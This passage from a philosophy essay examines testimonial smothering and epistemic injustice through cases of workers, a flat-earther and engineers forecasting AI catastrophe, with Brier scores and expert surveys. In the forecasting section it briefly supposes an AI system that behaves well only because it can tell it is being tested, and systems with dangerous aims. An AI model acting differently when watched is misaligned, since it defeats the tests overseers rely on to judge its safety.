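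Ana is in a much better position than Tom Robinson, because she can escape the label by keeping her forecast to herself, whereas he couldn't stop being Black. But this doesn't show that she suffers no wrong, since her silence is what she would be complaining about.

### Well paid but dependent

Some AI researchers are well paid but junior, on a work visa, or dependent on one employer or funder. Whether this counts as marginalisation depends on the definition. In a summary of Lee's idea in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, the speaker expects trouble because she belongs to a "non-dominant identity group". Junior engineers aren't an identity group, though immigrants may be. Goetze uses the term more broadly, and says that a student may be marginalised simply by how a particular class sets up the difference in power between student and teacher. The same could easily be true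 of an engineer and her manager.

If power within a single setting can be enough, a conservative student with a hostile professor sometimes has a good claim to have been smothered, which fits badly with Goetze's verdict on him. If the power must be part of a pattern across society, neither he nor most junior engineers have a good claim. Similarly, anyone who counts Ana's dependence on a manager who dislikes gloomy forecasts must also count Ben's dependence on donors who dislike reassuring ones.

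Some kinds of dependence are also more serious than others. Being junior is temporary, and most people go through it. A researcher whose visa depends on her job may have to leave the country if she loses the job, and a large salary won't let her stay. This comes closest to what Fricker means by systematic, because it affects her life well beyond work. Relying on one funder is serious if a few donors support the whole field, since Ben could then lose his career along with his job. An engineer with savings and three other offers is hardly dependent at all.

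Dependence mostly explains why someone fears punishment, and a speaker who fears only punishment isn't smothering her testimony. But dependence can also affect whether her hearers understand her. They may habitually discount what junior people say, telling Ana that she will calm down after a few years in the job, or Ben that he will start to worry. Dependence also makes a misunderstanding harder to correct. A senior researcher can call a meeting to explain her forecast again, and her colleagues will put up with it, while a junior one on a visa may get a single sentence and not dare to try a second if the first goes wrong. In both these ways, dependence is a relevant disadvantage, even for someone who earns a great deal.

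This disadvantage can also combine with more familiar ones. Dembroff and Whitcomb note that two mild prejudices may together cause a hearer to reject testimony he would have accepted if he had only one of them. Two mild biases could also combine to make a hearer misunderstand a speaker. Colin may be slightly inclined to hear women as anxious and to hear talk of catastrophe as anxiety. Mara may half-suspect that people from Ben's country are careless about safety, and half-suspect anyone who gives a low number.

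Employers can partly address this by collecting forecasts anonymously. That would protect the researcher on a visa, and Colin wouldn't know that a woman had written "10%". But he could still read the number and think "doomer", because, as Davis says of anonymous grading and peer review, there is no obvious way to make the content anonymous.

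## Whether the withheld claim must be true, known or justified

Dotson's three conditions don't require the speaker to be right, either. Suppose Rosa, a foreign worker in a factory, wants to tell her manager that a cleaning solvent is making people ill. He believes that foreign workers talk about illness only when they want compensation. When she starts to describe the headaches on her shift, he asks how much money she wants. She says she doesn't want any, and he takes this for bargaining. He has already cut the hours of another worker he suspected of preparing a claim. So Rosa tells him that the ventilation could be better and doesn't mention the solvent.

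Rosa's silence meets all three conditions. The manager easily mistakes her report for a demand, and she could lose hours of work as a result. He has misunderstood her twice without noticing. His belief about foreign workers harms her and makes the misunderstanding predictable. But these facts don't show whether the solvent is making anyone ill, or whether Rosa has good reason to think it is. Philosophers could reasonably disagree about whether either matters.

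### If the speaker has to know

Much of the vocabulary in this field suggests that only someone who knows a thing can be wronged when she withholds it. Fricker describes victims as wronged in their capacity as knowers and, in testimonial injustice, as givers of knowledge. Warman's archetypal smothered speaker "knows that p". Dotson defines quieting as a failure to identify the speaker as a knower, and an audience can't fail in this way unless the speaker is one.

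McGlynn, in *Epistemic Injustice*, illustrates this last point with a sincere, competent speaker whose evidence happens to be misleading. A racist audience dismisses what he says without any independent grounds for doubting him. He gets less credibility than he should, so he suffers an injustice on Fricker's definition. But he didn't know what he claimed, so his audience hasn't mistaken a knower for someone ignorant, and he apparently hasn't suffered what Dotson calls quieting. If smothering is just anticipated quieting, as Warman holds, then a smothered speaker would also have to know what she is withholding.

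The knowledge view also explains simply why smothering is bad. Testimony is one of the main ways people share knowledge. If Rosa knows that the solvent is harmful, her manager's ignorance keeps that fact from everyone who works there. But it seems odd to complain about her silence if she is mistaken, because it has kept them from believing something false.

### If she only needs good support

A more moderate view is that hearers owe a hearing to any claim the speaker is entitled to make, that is, any claim she has enough evidence to put forward in the way she does. How much evidence is enough depends on the norm of assertion, the rule for when a person may properly state something as fact.

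Timothy Williamson holds that one must "assert p only if one knows that p". This rule explains why "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to almost any flat statement, and why you shouldn't tell a friend that her lottery ticket has lost before you have seen the result, even though it almost certainly has. But if Williamson is right, the entitlement view adds nothing to the knowledge view, because Rosa may state only what she knows.

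Jennifer Lackey proposes a weaker norm, on which a speaker should make a claim only if it is *reasonable* for her to believe it and she makes it at least partly for that reason. One of her examples is a teacher who believes in creationism because of her faith but tells her class that humans evolved, because she can see that the evidence supports it. The teacher doesn't believe that humans evolved, so she doesn't know it, yet she seems to be doing her job properly. Lackey also argues that knowledge isn't always enough. An expert who learned a fact in her own field from a colleague, and knows nothing else that bears on it, shouldn't assert it as an expert.

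On the weaker norm, a speaker can be entitled to say something false, because good evidence sometimes misleads. This is the most plausible version of the entitlement view. It protects careful speakers who turn out to be wrong, but doesn't require anyone to listen to made-up claims. Hearers have limited time, and a speaker who made no effort to find evidence has little reason to complain that they made no effort to listen to her.

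Both norms apply to flat statements, but people often speak more tentatively. *Assertion, Testimony, And The Epistemic Significance of Speech* describes a speaker with such high standards that even her speculations are very reliable. A hearer who knows her record has good reason to rely on such a speculation, even though the speaker hasn't asserted it. So Rosa might be entitled to say "I suspect it's the solvent" when she isn't entitled to say "It's the solvent".

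### If neither is required

On the inclusive view, a hearer can wrong anyone who is honestly trying to inform him, whatever the quality of the claim. Its defenders can point out that Dotson's conditions concern the hearer and the danger of speaking to him. They can add that a "capacity as a knower" is an ability, which a person still has when she is wrong. McGlynn describes people as acting in that capacity when they inquire and reason to *gain* knowledge, as well as when they share it. Fricker has since widened her definition to cover wrongs done to someone as an "epistemic agent". McGlynn takes epistemic agency to include gathering evidence and passing on one's justification.

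Luzzi (2023), in *Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices*, cites Christopher Hookway's argument that testimonial injustice can target questions and hypotheses as well as assertions. If a student asks whether a sample might be contaminated, and the teacher dismisses the question as mere cheek, he shuts her out of the inquiry even though she asked because she didn't know the answer.

On the inclusive view, the speaker must still be honest. A con man may abandon his pitch because a pensioner keeps misunderstanding it, but he never wanted the pensioner to learn anything, so he is not smothering testimony.

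### Four versions of Rosa's claim

The differences show up when Rosa's reasons change and everything about her manager stays the same. In each version, she believes the solvent is making people ill.

In the first version, she has a correct laboratory report on the factory air and knows that the solvent is harmful. In the second, the solvent is harmful, but she believes this only because she dreamt it. In the third, she has a laboratory report, but the laboratory mixed up two samples and the solvent is harmless. In the fourth, her belief again comes only from a dream, and the solvent is harmless.

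| Rosa's claim | Knowledge view | Entitlement view (Lackey's norm) | Inclusive view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Wronged | Wronged | Wronged |
| True but unsupported | Not wronged | Not wronged | Wronged |
| False but well supported | Not wronged | Wronged | Wronged |
| False and unsupported | Not wronged | Not wronged | Wronged |

Truth more plausibly matters as a part of knowledge than by itself. A fourth possible view requires only that the claim be true. It would cover Rosa when she dreams something that happens to be true, but not when she relies on a laboratory report that contains a mistake, which seems hard to justify.

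The third version is the most awkward for the knowledge view. Rosa acted responsibly when she got the air tested, read the result and tried to tell the man in charge. Most people would say that he treated her badly, and few would change their minds on learning about the mix-up.

The dream versions are harder for the inclusive view. A manager can't stop production every time someone has a bad dream, and he would have good reason not to believe Rosa if she said she had dreamt it. But in this story he decides that she wants money before he hears why she is worried, and he would have decided the same if she had brought the report. On the entitlement view, he does nothing wrong in two of the four versions, because of a fact about her evidence that he never tried to discover.

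A defender of the entitlement view could reply that people can owe things without knowing it. A man who has forgotten about a loan still has to repay it, and a man who wrongly thinks he has a loan owes nothing. That is fair, but the comparison leaves out the purpose of a hearing, which is usually how we find out whether a speaker has any support for her claim. If she needed that support before anyone owed her even a minute's attention, hearers would have to know what they would learn from the conversation before they could know whether to start it.

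So the entitlement view looks right about belief, and about long meetings, but too strict about the first minute.

### The argument from luck

Suppose Inés works at the company's other factory, which has the same manager. Like Rosa, she has a laboratory report saying that the solvent is making people ill. Both women have checked that the laboratory is good, and their reports look the same. The manager asks both of them how much money they want, and both give up and mention the ventilation instead. Rosa's report is correct, but Inés's is wrong because the laboratory mixed up her samples. Her factory uses a different, harmless solvent.

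On the knowledge view, the manager has wronged Rosa but not Inés. Yet he said the same things to both of them, for the same reason, and read neither report. The only difference between the two cases is a careless technician's mistake in a laboratory the manager has never visited.

Williamson equates a person's evidence with what she knows, so one of his followers might deny that the two women had the same evidence. Rosa knew that the solvent was harmful, and Inés didn't. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't help much here, because Rosa couldn't have shown the extra evidence to the manager, and he couldn't have responded to it.

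A better reply is that luck often makes a moral difference. The law, at least, treats a drunk driver who hits nobody as less of a wrongdoer than one who kills a child. Perhaps the manager was lucky with Inés in the same way. But the driver who hits nobody has no particular victim, whereas the manager accused Inés to her face. A closer comparison is a thief who steals two wallets and finds one empty. Its owner has lost less, but the thief has still robbed him. If smothering works like that, luck changes how much is lost but not the wrong itself.

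Fricker's own treatment of luck supports the same conclusion. McGlynn retells her example of an honest man whose hearers take him for a liar because he avoids eye contact and keeps pausing out of discomfort. Since these are often signs of lying, Fricker says the hearers have done nothing wrong, and the man has suffered bad luck rather than an injustice. If bad luck doesn't make a careful hearer unjust, it would be strange if a prejudiced hearer could avoid being unjust through good luck.

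Her example is disputed. McGlynn reports a variant by Ishani Maitra in which the nervous speaker is reporting her own rape, and a police officer dismisses her because of her manner without checking anything. Maitra thinks he wrongs her even if the stereotype about shifty people is reliable. McGlynn wonders whether the officer has simply failed to do his job. But in both versions the verdict depends only on what the hearer did with the evidence he had, and that is the same for Rosa and Inés.

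Claims about the future make the problem worse. Suppose both women have inspection data showing that nine out of ten valves like theirs fail within a year, and each wants to say in March that hers will fail. By December, Rosa's has failed and Inés's hasn't. If only a true claim counts, the manager's conduct in March became a wrong to Rosa in December, although he had done nothing new. On the knowledge view, he wronged neither woman, because neither knew in March that her valve would fail. That verdict is consistent, but it means that nobody can be smothered over a forecast that falls short of knowledge, however good the data. The same argument applies if the data show that nine out of ten valves last the year, and the women want to reassure a manager who hears reassurance from foreigners as laziness.

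### When there is no knowledge to give

On Perrine's account, testimonial injustice interferes with a person's capacity to give knowledge, which consists of having the knowledge and being able to communicate it. Smothering interferes with this capacity by leading the speaker herself to hold back. Read strictly, this account favours the knowledge view. Inés had no knowledge about the solvent to give, so it seems nothing could have stopped her from giving it.

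But a capacity is more general than a single use of it. One of Perrine's examples is baseball before 1947, when the major league kept out many Black players who were good enough to play in it. The league interfered with each player's capacity to play, even if he would have missed every ball in a particular game. In the same way, the manager interferes with Inés's capacity to tell people what she has learned, even though she would have been wrong on this occasion.

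Perrine also counts interference with the capacity to *acquire* knowledge, as when someone can't get an education or a parent can't do her research for lack of childcare. A speaker who has to keep quiet loses some chances to learn. If Inés could have shown the manager her report, he might have noticed that it named a solvent they didn't use, so her mistake gives her more reason to want a competent hearer.

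In a footnote, Perrine doubts whether knowledge itself is what matters. He suggests that almost all the usual examples would also fit a less catchy description, in which the victim suffers harm as a reliable believer or testifier. Reliable people are sometimes wrong, so this would cover Inés, but it wouldn't obviously cover Rosa when she relies on her dream. If she is usually sensible, the manager is interfering with a valuable ability that she is using badly in this case. If she believes all her dreams, she has little ability to give knowledge in this area, so on Perrine's account the manager has less to interfere with.

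Perrine doesn't think disbelief by itself interferes with anyone, because a speaker who has communicated her information has used her capacity whether or not the hearer accepts it. However, he describes smothering more loosely, saying that speakers may silence themselves after a record of not being *believed*. Such a record can discourage a speaker, but smothering in Dotson's sense requires hearers who are unable to understand her.

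### How much credibility a speaker is owed

If a claim's falsity doesn't excuse a hearer who misunderstands it, does it excuse one who understands and doubts it? Fricker holds that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that she is offering the truth. Suppose one laboratory report in a hundred contains a serious mistake, and the manager can't tell which. He should then be about 99% confident in what each report says, including the mistaken one. Inés is owed as much credibility as Rosa, because nobody can yet tell that Inés's report is the mistaken one.

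Lackey, in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, also separates credibility from truth. A person can be credible and wrong on a particular occasion, or right without being credible. But she thinks Fricker's rule is unclear about when hearers have to judge a speaker. Nobody has to assess every passer-by, and a surgeon taking out an appendix needn't form a view on what the nurses are saying about the weather. Yet male scientists wrong their female colleagues if they never consider whether those colleagues are reliable, even though the men have made no judgement that could fail to match the evidence.

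Lackey also argues that people are answerable for evidence they *should* have. If her daughter is supposed to bring the cat in on winter nights but doesn't look for him because she is texting her friends, she can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know he was outside. The manager's position is similar. His low opinion of Rosa's claim may match the little he has heard, but he is responsible for safety and should know about the report in her bag.

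Speakers whose claims are well supported can also get too much credibility. Lackey's example is the prosecution of carers for shaking babies. Doctors told American courts that three symptoms together could only be caused by shaking, and in 1996 a court convicted Audrey Edmunds based on such testimony, although she had always said she was innocent. From 2001, research showed that infections and other illnesses could produce the same symptoms. Lackey thinks the courts let a single expert outweigh almost anything the defence could offer. The doctors were entitled to make their claim, but that didn't entitle them to have it settle the matter at Edmunds's expense.

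Luzzi's *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)* raises a different possibility, that a hearer can give a speaker exactly the right amount of credibility and still wrong her. In its example, Selma tells Hosni that there is a barn in the field by the petrol station, and Hosni believes her as readily as he would believe anyone. But he is dogmatically convinced that people from Selma's group never know anything. He thinks a divine being arranges for their beliefs to be true and justified only in the way that a person's belief about the time is when she looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Hosni therefore refuses to see Selma as a knower, even though he gives her all the credibility she is due.

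Luzzi originally suggested that Fricker could deal with such cases by requiring hearers to regard the speaker as *knowing* what she says. He later withdrew this suggestion because of a more realistic example. Kelly is a Black lawyer with an upper-class accent, and her colleague Alex is biased against Black people and in favour of people who sound upper-class. The two biases happen to cancel out, so Alex believes Kelly exactly as much as the evidence supports and takes her to know what she says. Luzzi argues that this is still unjust, because prejudice shaped Alex's judgement and a second prejudice doesn't right the wrong of the first. He responds to the objection that Kelly's life goes no worse by arguing that a person who steals your passwords and offers them for sale has treated you unjustly even if nobody buys them.

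Selma and Kelly are both believed, and both know what they are talking about, so Luzzi's examples have to be extended to cover a false claim. Suppose Rosa's only evidence that the solvent is harmful is her dream, and a supervisor understands her perfectly. He gives her claim a credence of about 5%, which is what the evidence supports, but he does so because he thinks foreigners exaggerate. The fact that her evidence is a dream plays no part. If Alex wrongs Kelly, it is hard to see how this supervisor avoids wronging Rosa. The same prejudice could lead him to doubt another foreigner whose complaint is backed by a laboratory report.

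That wouldn't make Rosa's later silence smothering, because her hearer understood her. Luzzi's argument supports the more limited conclusion that a hearer can't defend his treatment of a speaker just by pointing out that her claim deserved little belief. Even this conclusion is less secure for Rosa than for Kelly, because someone who holds the knowledge view could accept everything Luzzi says about Kelly, who does know, and deny that it applies to Rosa.

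Some reasons to believe a person may have nothing to do with evidence. Malcolm (2018), in *Testimonial Insult*, argues that we insult someone when we disbelieve her because we doubt her credibility, and that since we have moral reason not to insult people, we sometimes have a moral reason to believe them. He acknowledges that moral reasons for belief are controversial. They also seem unnecessary in Rosa's case. Her manager could avoid insulting her without yet believing her, by saying that headaches have many causes and that he will get the air tested.

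### Flat-earthers

The most obvious objection to the inclusive view is that it covers too many people. If the withheld claim needs to be neither true nor supported, people who think the Earth is flat can say that scientists are smothering their testimony. A concept designed for women who can't safely talk about violence shouldn't also cover flat-earthers.

Flat-earthers do have complaints of this general kind. Munro's *Conspiracy Theories, Epistemic Self-Identity, and Epistemic Territory* discusses interviews that other researchers conducted at a flat-earth conference in 2017. Many attendees appealed to things they had seen themselves. One, who had grown up by the sea and often flown between California and Vermont, said the horizon always looked flat. Another said that still water in Michigan always freezes flat. Some said that critics called them crazy or tried to shut down debate. One complained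 that the astronomer Neil deGrasse Tyson "just insults" people instead of having a real conversation.

But most of this is disbelief, some of it rude. An astronomer who laughs at the claim that the Earth is flat has normally understood it. He can say what it implies and why it is false, for example by pointing out that ships disappear over the horizon from the bottom up. He has given the speaker uptake, so Dotson's second condition excludes the case without requiring that the claim be true. The case also fails the third condition, because his knowledge of astronomy isn't pernicious ignorance.

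Nor are these speakers truncating their testimony. They went to a conference and told researchers about it at length.

The reply doesn't cover every conversation, because a person may laugh at flat-earthers without knowing what they think, and the interviews report only one side. Some flat-earthers may keep quiet at family dinners where nobody can follow them. Still, the inclusive view doesn't protect people merely because others reject their claims, and most of the objection concerns such rejection.

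### A crank who is misunderstood

The reply doesn't cover the following hypothetical case. Walter, a retired surveyor, belongs to an astronomy club and thinks that the Earth is flat. He once shone a laser across a lake and saw no sign of a curve. His claim is false. It also has far too little support, because he didn't account for how air bends light and has never addressed the rest of the evidence.

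When Walter mentions the lake to the club's chair, she thinks he is accusing astronomers of a criminal conspiracy. He says he thinks they have made an honest mistake. She replies that such people always say that, and begins to worry that he will damage the telescope. Everything she knows about flat-earthers comes from one documentary about conspiracy theorists. When another member with odd opinions loses his key to the observatory, Walter decides to talk only about lenses.

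The chair is ignorant of a possibility that Munro points out, which is that a person who thinks he has seen that the Earth is flat may conclude only that the scientists are mistaken, without thinking that anyone is hiding it. Her picture of flat-earthers would make her misread any who think this way, and Walter could lose his evenings at the telescope because of it. She has misunderstood him, taken his correction as more proof that she is right, and not noticed her mistake. All three of Dotson's conditions appear to be met.

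On the entitlement view, Walter has suffered no epistemic wrong, because he was not entitled to assert that the Earth is flat. Defenders of the view can add that the chair may have wronged him in some ordinary way, by being unfair or unkind. The view is reasonable, and it reserves the term "smothering" for cases that most people care about more.

But the chair's mistake was about what Walter believed and what he was trying to tell her. An explanation of how air bends light might have helped him, but she couldn't give him one because she thought they were talking about a crime. It is reasonable to say that this wronged him as an inquirer. Part of what he wanted to tell her was also worth taking seriously. Munro uses the sociologist John Heritage's idea of "epistemic territory" to describe the subjects on which we treat someone as the authority, which usually include their own experiences.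 Although the chair knows more than Walter about the shape of the Earth, she doesn't know more than he does about what he saw at the lake.

It would be absurd to require everyone to hear Walter out. Like the duty in Lackey's point about passers-by, a duty to understand can be conditional. The club's members may go and look at Saturn instead. But if the chair is going to answer Walter or take away his key, she should first find out what he is saying. That usually takes a minute or two and doesn't commit her to any view about the shape of the Earth. She may still refuse to let him give talks to schoolchildren, since her reason for refusing would still hold if she fully understood his views.

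Listeners can therefore owe a speaker understanding even when they don't owe belief. This obligation has a limit, because some speech has no clear content. If Walter said that the Earth was flat on weekdays and refused to explain, nobody could be blamed for failing to understand him.

The case for understanding people like Walter doesn't depend on changing their minds, though one might hope that better understanding would also make them more reasonable. Munro describes twentieth-century Canadians who wrote to their government to report UFOs. Officials were often dismissive, and some of the writers concluded that there must be a cover-up. But Munro calls much of his evidence for this pattern anecdotal, and the officials seem to have understood the letters well enough.

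### The speaker's wrong and the community's loss

Much of the appeal of the knowledge view comes from confusing what a hearer does to the speaker with what everyone else misses as a result. What others miss depends a great deal on whether the speaker knows the claim. If Rosa knows that the solvent is harmful, her colleagues go on having headaches because she can't say so. If it is harmful but she only dreamt that it was, they lose a true claim that they would have had little reason to accept. Astronomers lose nothing when Walter keeps quiet about the lake, and if the solvent is harmless, Rosa's silence may save the company the cost of replacing it.

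The community can also lose something when nobody has wronged the speaker. A shy chemist may keep a discovery to herself even though her colleagues would have listened carefully and understood it. The community could lose far more from her silence than from Rosa's, but her silence isn't smothering.

Dotson's definitions make it harder to separate the harm that ignorance causes from a wrong done to the speaker. McGlynn discusses Dotson's example of a small child who doesn't understand a warning about fire and burns something down. The property may belong to somebody who took no part in the conversation, and losing it isn't an epistemic harm, yet Dotson counts the case as epistemic violence. That makes sense if the aim is to trace the damage ignorance does, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the person who gave the warning has a complaint.

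Silencing workers can also harm the community even if a particular withheld claim is false. If 99 reports in a hundred are right, a factory whose workers can't make them will miss 99 real dangers for every false alarm it avoids. The manager can't know in advance that Inés's report is the exception, so not listening is a bad policy even though it does no damage in her case.

Keeping the two apart also clarifies what hindsight can change. If the manager eventually learns that the laboratory mixed up Inés's samples, he can be glad he didn't pay for a new solvent, but he still owes her an apology for assuming that she was after money.

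## What a speaker may be entitled to say about an uncertain future

Rosa wanted to state a fact about a solvent, and Walter one about the Earth. Someone with a forecast has more choice about what to say. Ana, the engineer, could tell her colleagues that she puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, or she could just ask how they would notice a fault in their tests. Evidence that justifies asking the question might be far too weak to support the 10% estimate. Ben, who puts the probability below 0.1%, has the same choice. Whether either of them is entitled to speak therefore depends on what they want to say.

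### Five forms of one forecast

| Form | Ana | Ben | Support it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prediction | "AI will cause a catastrophe." | "AI won't cause a catastrophe." | Enough to believe it or, on stricter views, to know it |
| Stated credence | "I'd put it at 10%." | "I'd put it below 0.1%." | Evidence that favours roughly this number over very different ones |
| Conditional claim | "If AI systems run their own safety tests, it's 20%." | "If companies keep testing as they do now, it's 0.05%." | Evidence that links the condition to the outcome |
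| Hypothesis for discussion | "Maybe the system behaves well because it can tell we're testing it." | "Maybe it failed because we designed the test badly." | Some reason to look into it |
| Question | "How would we notice if it could tell?" | "How would we notice if our tests were too harsh?" | Knowledge of whatever the question takes for granted |

Ana isn't entitled to the flat prediction, because she doesn't believe it. If people may assert only what they know, Ben isn't entitled to his either. But predicting may be easier to justify than asserting. *Iffy predictions and proper expectations* (Benton and Turri, 2013) connects prediction with the standards for *expecting* something, and Ben does expect no catastrophe. *Assertion Is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst, 2022) argues that even assertion requires only belief, and that belief requires a fairly low level of confidence.

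Ana is 90% confident that there will be no catastrophe, so on a weak enough standard she is entitled to say "AI won't cause a catastrophe", just as Ben would. Both would be sincere, but their colleagues would never learn how far apart their estimates are, which makes a flat prediction a bad way to talk about a small chance of something terrible.

When Ana says "I'd put it at 10%", she may only be reporting her state of mind. She is entitled to do that as long as she is honest, even if she got the number from a horoscope. Usually, though, she also means that the evidence supports a figure of about 10% and that her colleagues should take it seriously. To be entitled to say that, she needs evidence against both 0.1% and 60%, but she doesn't have to rule out 8%.

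The conditional claims don't require either of them to know what companies will do. An engineer who has studied safety tests for years and knows nothing about business could be entitled to Ana's 20% without an overall estimate. One drawback is that nobody will check the claim if the condition never comes about.

Simion (2022) argues that a speaker may conjecture something only if she *knows* that she has some warrant for it, though not enough to believe it. This makes conjecture more demanding than assertion in one respect, since the speaker must have assessed her evidence. Ana could meet the requirement by citing one strange test result, and Ben by citing an error in the test's instructions. A colleague with no evidence to cite could still ask a question.

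A question can also presuppose too much. Whitcomb, in *Lysistrata's Lament*, cites the view that people should know what their questions presuppose, and lists many ways in which a question can be bad, such as being loaded, trivial or misleading. "How will we survive when the systems turn on us?" presupposes that the systems will turn on us, and "Why does everyone here exaggerate the risk?" presupposes that everyone does. Both speakers need evidence for what they presuppose, even though they are asking questions.

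The weaker forms also tell colleagues less, so a speaker can smother her testimony by choosing one of them. Suppose Ana could defend her 10% but asks about the tests instead, because her colleagues treat every number as a firm prediction. Mohamed calls this altering. If she asks because her evidence supports only the question, she hasn't held anything back. The question sounds the same in both cases, so her colleagues can't tell them apart without knowing what evidence she has.

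### Why one outcome doesn't refute a credence

If no catastrophe happens, Ana's 10% will look wrong to some people, although she expected that outcome. The usual way to assess such forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Compare Ana with the colleague who told her that he would say 1%:

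| Forecast | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

If there is no catastrophe, they both score well and he does slightly better. If there is one, they both score badly and she does somewhat better. Both forecasts allowed for either outcome, so neither outcome contradicts them.

The better score doesn't even have to go to the better forecaster. Suppose the right figure is 10%, in the sense that one in ten situations like this one would end in catastrophe. Ana has then made the best possible forecast, but nine times out of ten her colleague will get the better score. She comes out ahead only on average. If the right probability is p and the forecast is f, the average score is

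p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the last part, p(1 − p). The first part is zero only if her forecast equals p. When p is 10%, Ana's average is 0.09 and her colleague's is 0.0981. So people score best on average by giving the number they think is right, but the advantage shows only over many forecasts.

Calibration also takes many forecasts to check. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Weather forecasters get a new result every day. One day without the event favours a forecast of 1% over one of 10% by a factor of only 1.1, much as with Ana's and Ben's estimates. If the days are independent, 32 such days in a row favour the 1% forecast by a factor of about 21.

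Forecasts of an AI catastrophe can't be checked against 32 results. There will be at most one result, and if the catastrophe is bad enough, nobody will survive to score the forecasts. Well-calibrated forecasts can also be useless. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a man who says "30%" every morning will be well calibrated, but he won't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

### What can support the number instead

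Ana and Ben could start with their records on other questions. If Ana has made hundreds of forecasts about elections and product launches, and her 10% events happened about a tenth of the time, she probably knows how to turn evidence into a number. But those questions had answers within a year or two and resembled earlier ones. Ben also faces the problem that very low probabilities are hard to check on any subject. If he were perfectly calibrated and gave 0.1% to each of a thousand events, he should expect only one to happen. Very few people have a record long enough to show whether their 0.1% should have been 0.3%.

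They could also break the forecast into steps. Ana might think there is a 50% chance that companies will build systems capable of causing a catastrophe, a 50% chance that at least one such system will then have dangerous aims, and a 40% chance that people will fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives her 10%. This lets a colleague say which step he rejects. But if each estimate is ten percentage points too low, the answer should be 18%, and if each is ten points too high, about 5%. Ben can multiply his own steps to get below 0.1%, but his answer will be even more sensitive to such errors, since adding ten points to a step he puts at 5% triples the result.

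Tests on present systems are better evidence in one way, because anyone can repeat them. A failed test supports a higher estimate of the risk, and a passed test supports a lower one. But the systems that matter most to the forecast don't exist yet, and a test may not resemble the situation in which something goes wrong. The results therefore support claims about today's systems much more strongly than claims about the end of the century.

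The remaining source of support is what other forecasters think. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions. The median estimate of the chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters. For extinction, which the organisers defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive, the medians were 3% and about 0.4%.

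*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of a much larger group, which Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023. They asked some researchers for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was about 16% because a minority gave very high numbers. They asked others for the probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI. Those answers were higher, with a median of 10% and a mean of about 19%.

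The second result is a reason for caution about such figures. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. At least some of the answers evidently depended on the wording. They are also three or four years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

Ana's 10% is close to what the tournament's AI experts estimated for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, but well above their estimate for extinction. Ben's number is below the superforecasters' median for either event. Neither comparison is strong evidence about who is right, partly because forecasters who read the same authors can share the same mistakes. But the figures do show that "catastrophe" is too vague, since the experts' median changed by a factor of four with the definition. Ana and Ben should therefore say which event they mean before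 they defend a number.

### Whether a credence can be knowledge

Even with support this weak, they may know something about the risk, so someone who thinks only knowers can be smothered may not have to exclude them both. Moss (2018) argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* that credences can amount to knowledge, just as full beliefs can. Your 0.4 credence that it is raining outside can be knowledge, even though you don't know whether it is raining.

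Moss claims that a credence can itself be knowledge if it is good enough. Such knowledge isn't about probabilities in the world. *On Probabilistic Knowledge* (MacFarlane 2019) explains that, on this view, believing that snow is likely means having a high credence in snow, and doesn't require a belief about how often it snows on days like this.

A justified credence isn't enough, because it can fall short of knowledge. Suppose the organisers of a rodeo know that 60% of the audience climbed the fence to avoid paying, and that Elwood was in the audience. Their credence of 0.6 that he climbed it is justified. But Moss denies that they *know* he is 60% likely to have done it, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistics. This helps to explain why it would be wrong for them to sue him.

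Forecasts often rely on statistics of the same kind. Ben may be thinking of how rarely new technologies have caused catastrophes, and Ana of how often complicated systems fail. Either could be overlooking the possibility that AI is an exception. The comparison with Elwood is imperfect, because part of the trouble with suing him is moral. In a review of the book, Easwaran (2018) contrasts Elwood's case with that of someone who hears a bird and concludes that it is yellow because 90% of the birds that make that sound are yellow. Moss can count this conclusion as knowledge, because nobody owes the bird the individual attention that they owe Elwood. Nobody owes AI that attention either, but Ana and Ben work with AI systems every day, and it would be strange to ignore what they can see.

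*Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability* adds that a credence is knowledge only if its accuracy comes from the person's ability or skill, which is a hard condition to meet when nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes. Ana's 10% and Ben's figure of less than 0.1% are also incompatible, so at most one can be knowledge, and at present nobody can show which, if either. They have a better chance of knowing something vaguer. Perhaps they both know that a catastrophe is less likely than not, in which case someone who withheld only that claim would meet even the knowledge view's requirement.

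The main objection to Moss is that people can only know what is true, and it is hard to see how a probability like 10% could be true. In Easwaran's example, a restaurant is either to the left or to the right, so it is unclear how it could be true that it is probably to the left. Yet people do say it is true that the Earth will probably warm by at least 1°C in the next century, and false that it will probably warm by at least 10°C.

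MacFarlane supports the objection with a coin toss. Suppose you have tossed a fair coin but haven't looked at it, and you know that it is 50% likely to have landed heads. Then you look, see tails, and know that it is *not* 50% likely to have landed heads. Since you can't know two things that contradict each other, you have to deny that you knew the first. MacFarlane thinks it helps to say that such claims are true or false only relative to the assessor's information. Moss rejects this and says that the earlier belief was false but may have been justified.

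For Ana, this brings back the problem of luck. If the century ends without a catastrophe, people looking back will have to say that she never knew a catastrophe was 10% likely. On the knowledge view, whether her colleagues wronged her in 2026 would then depend on what happened decades later. Moss can say that Ana's credence was justified all along, but if that is what makes the colleagues' behaviour wrong, justification is enough and knowledge isn't needed.

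### What scientists may publish

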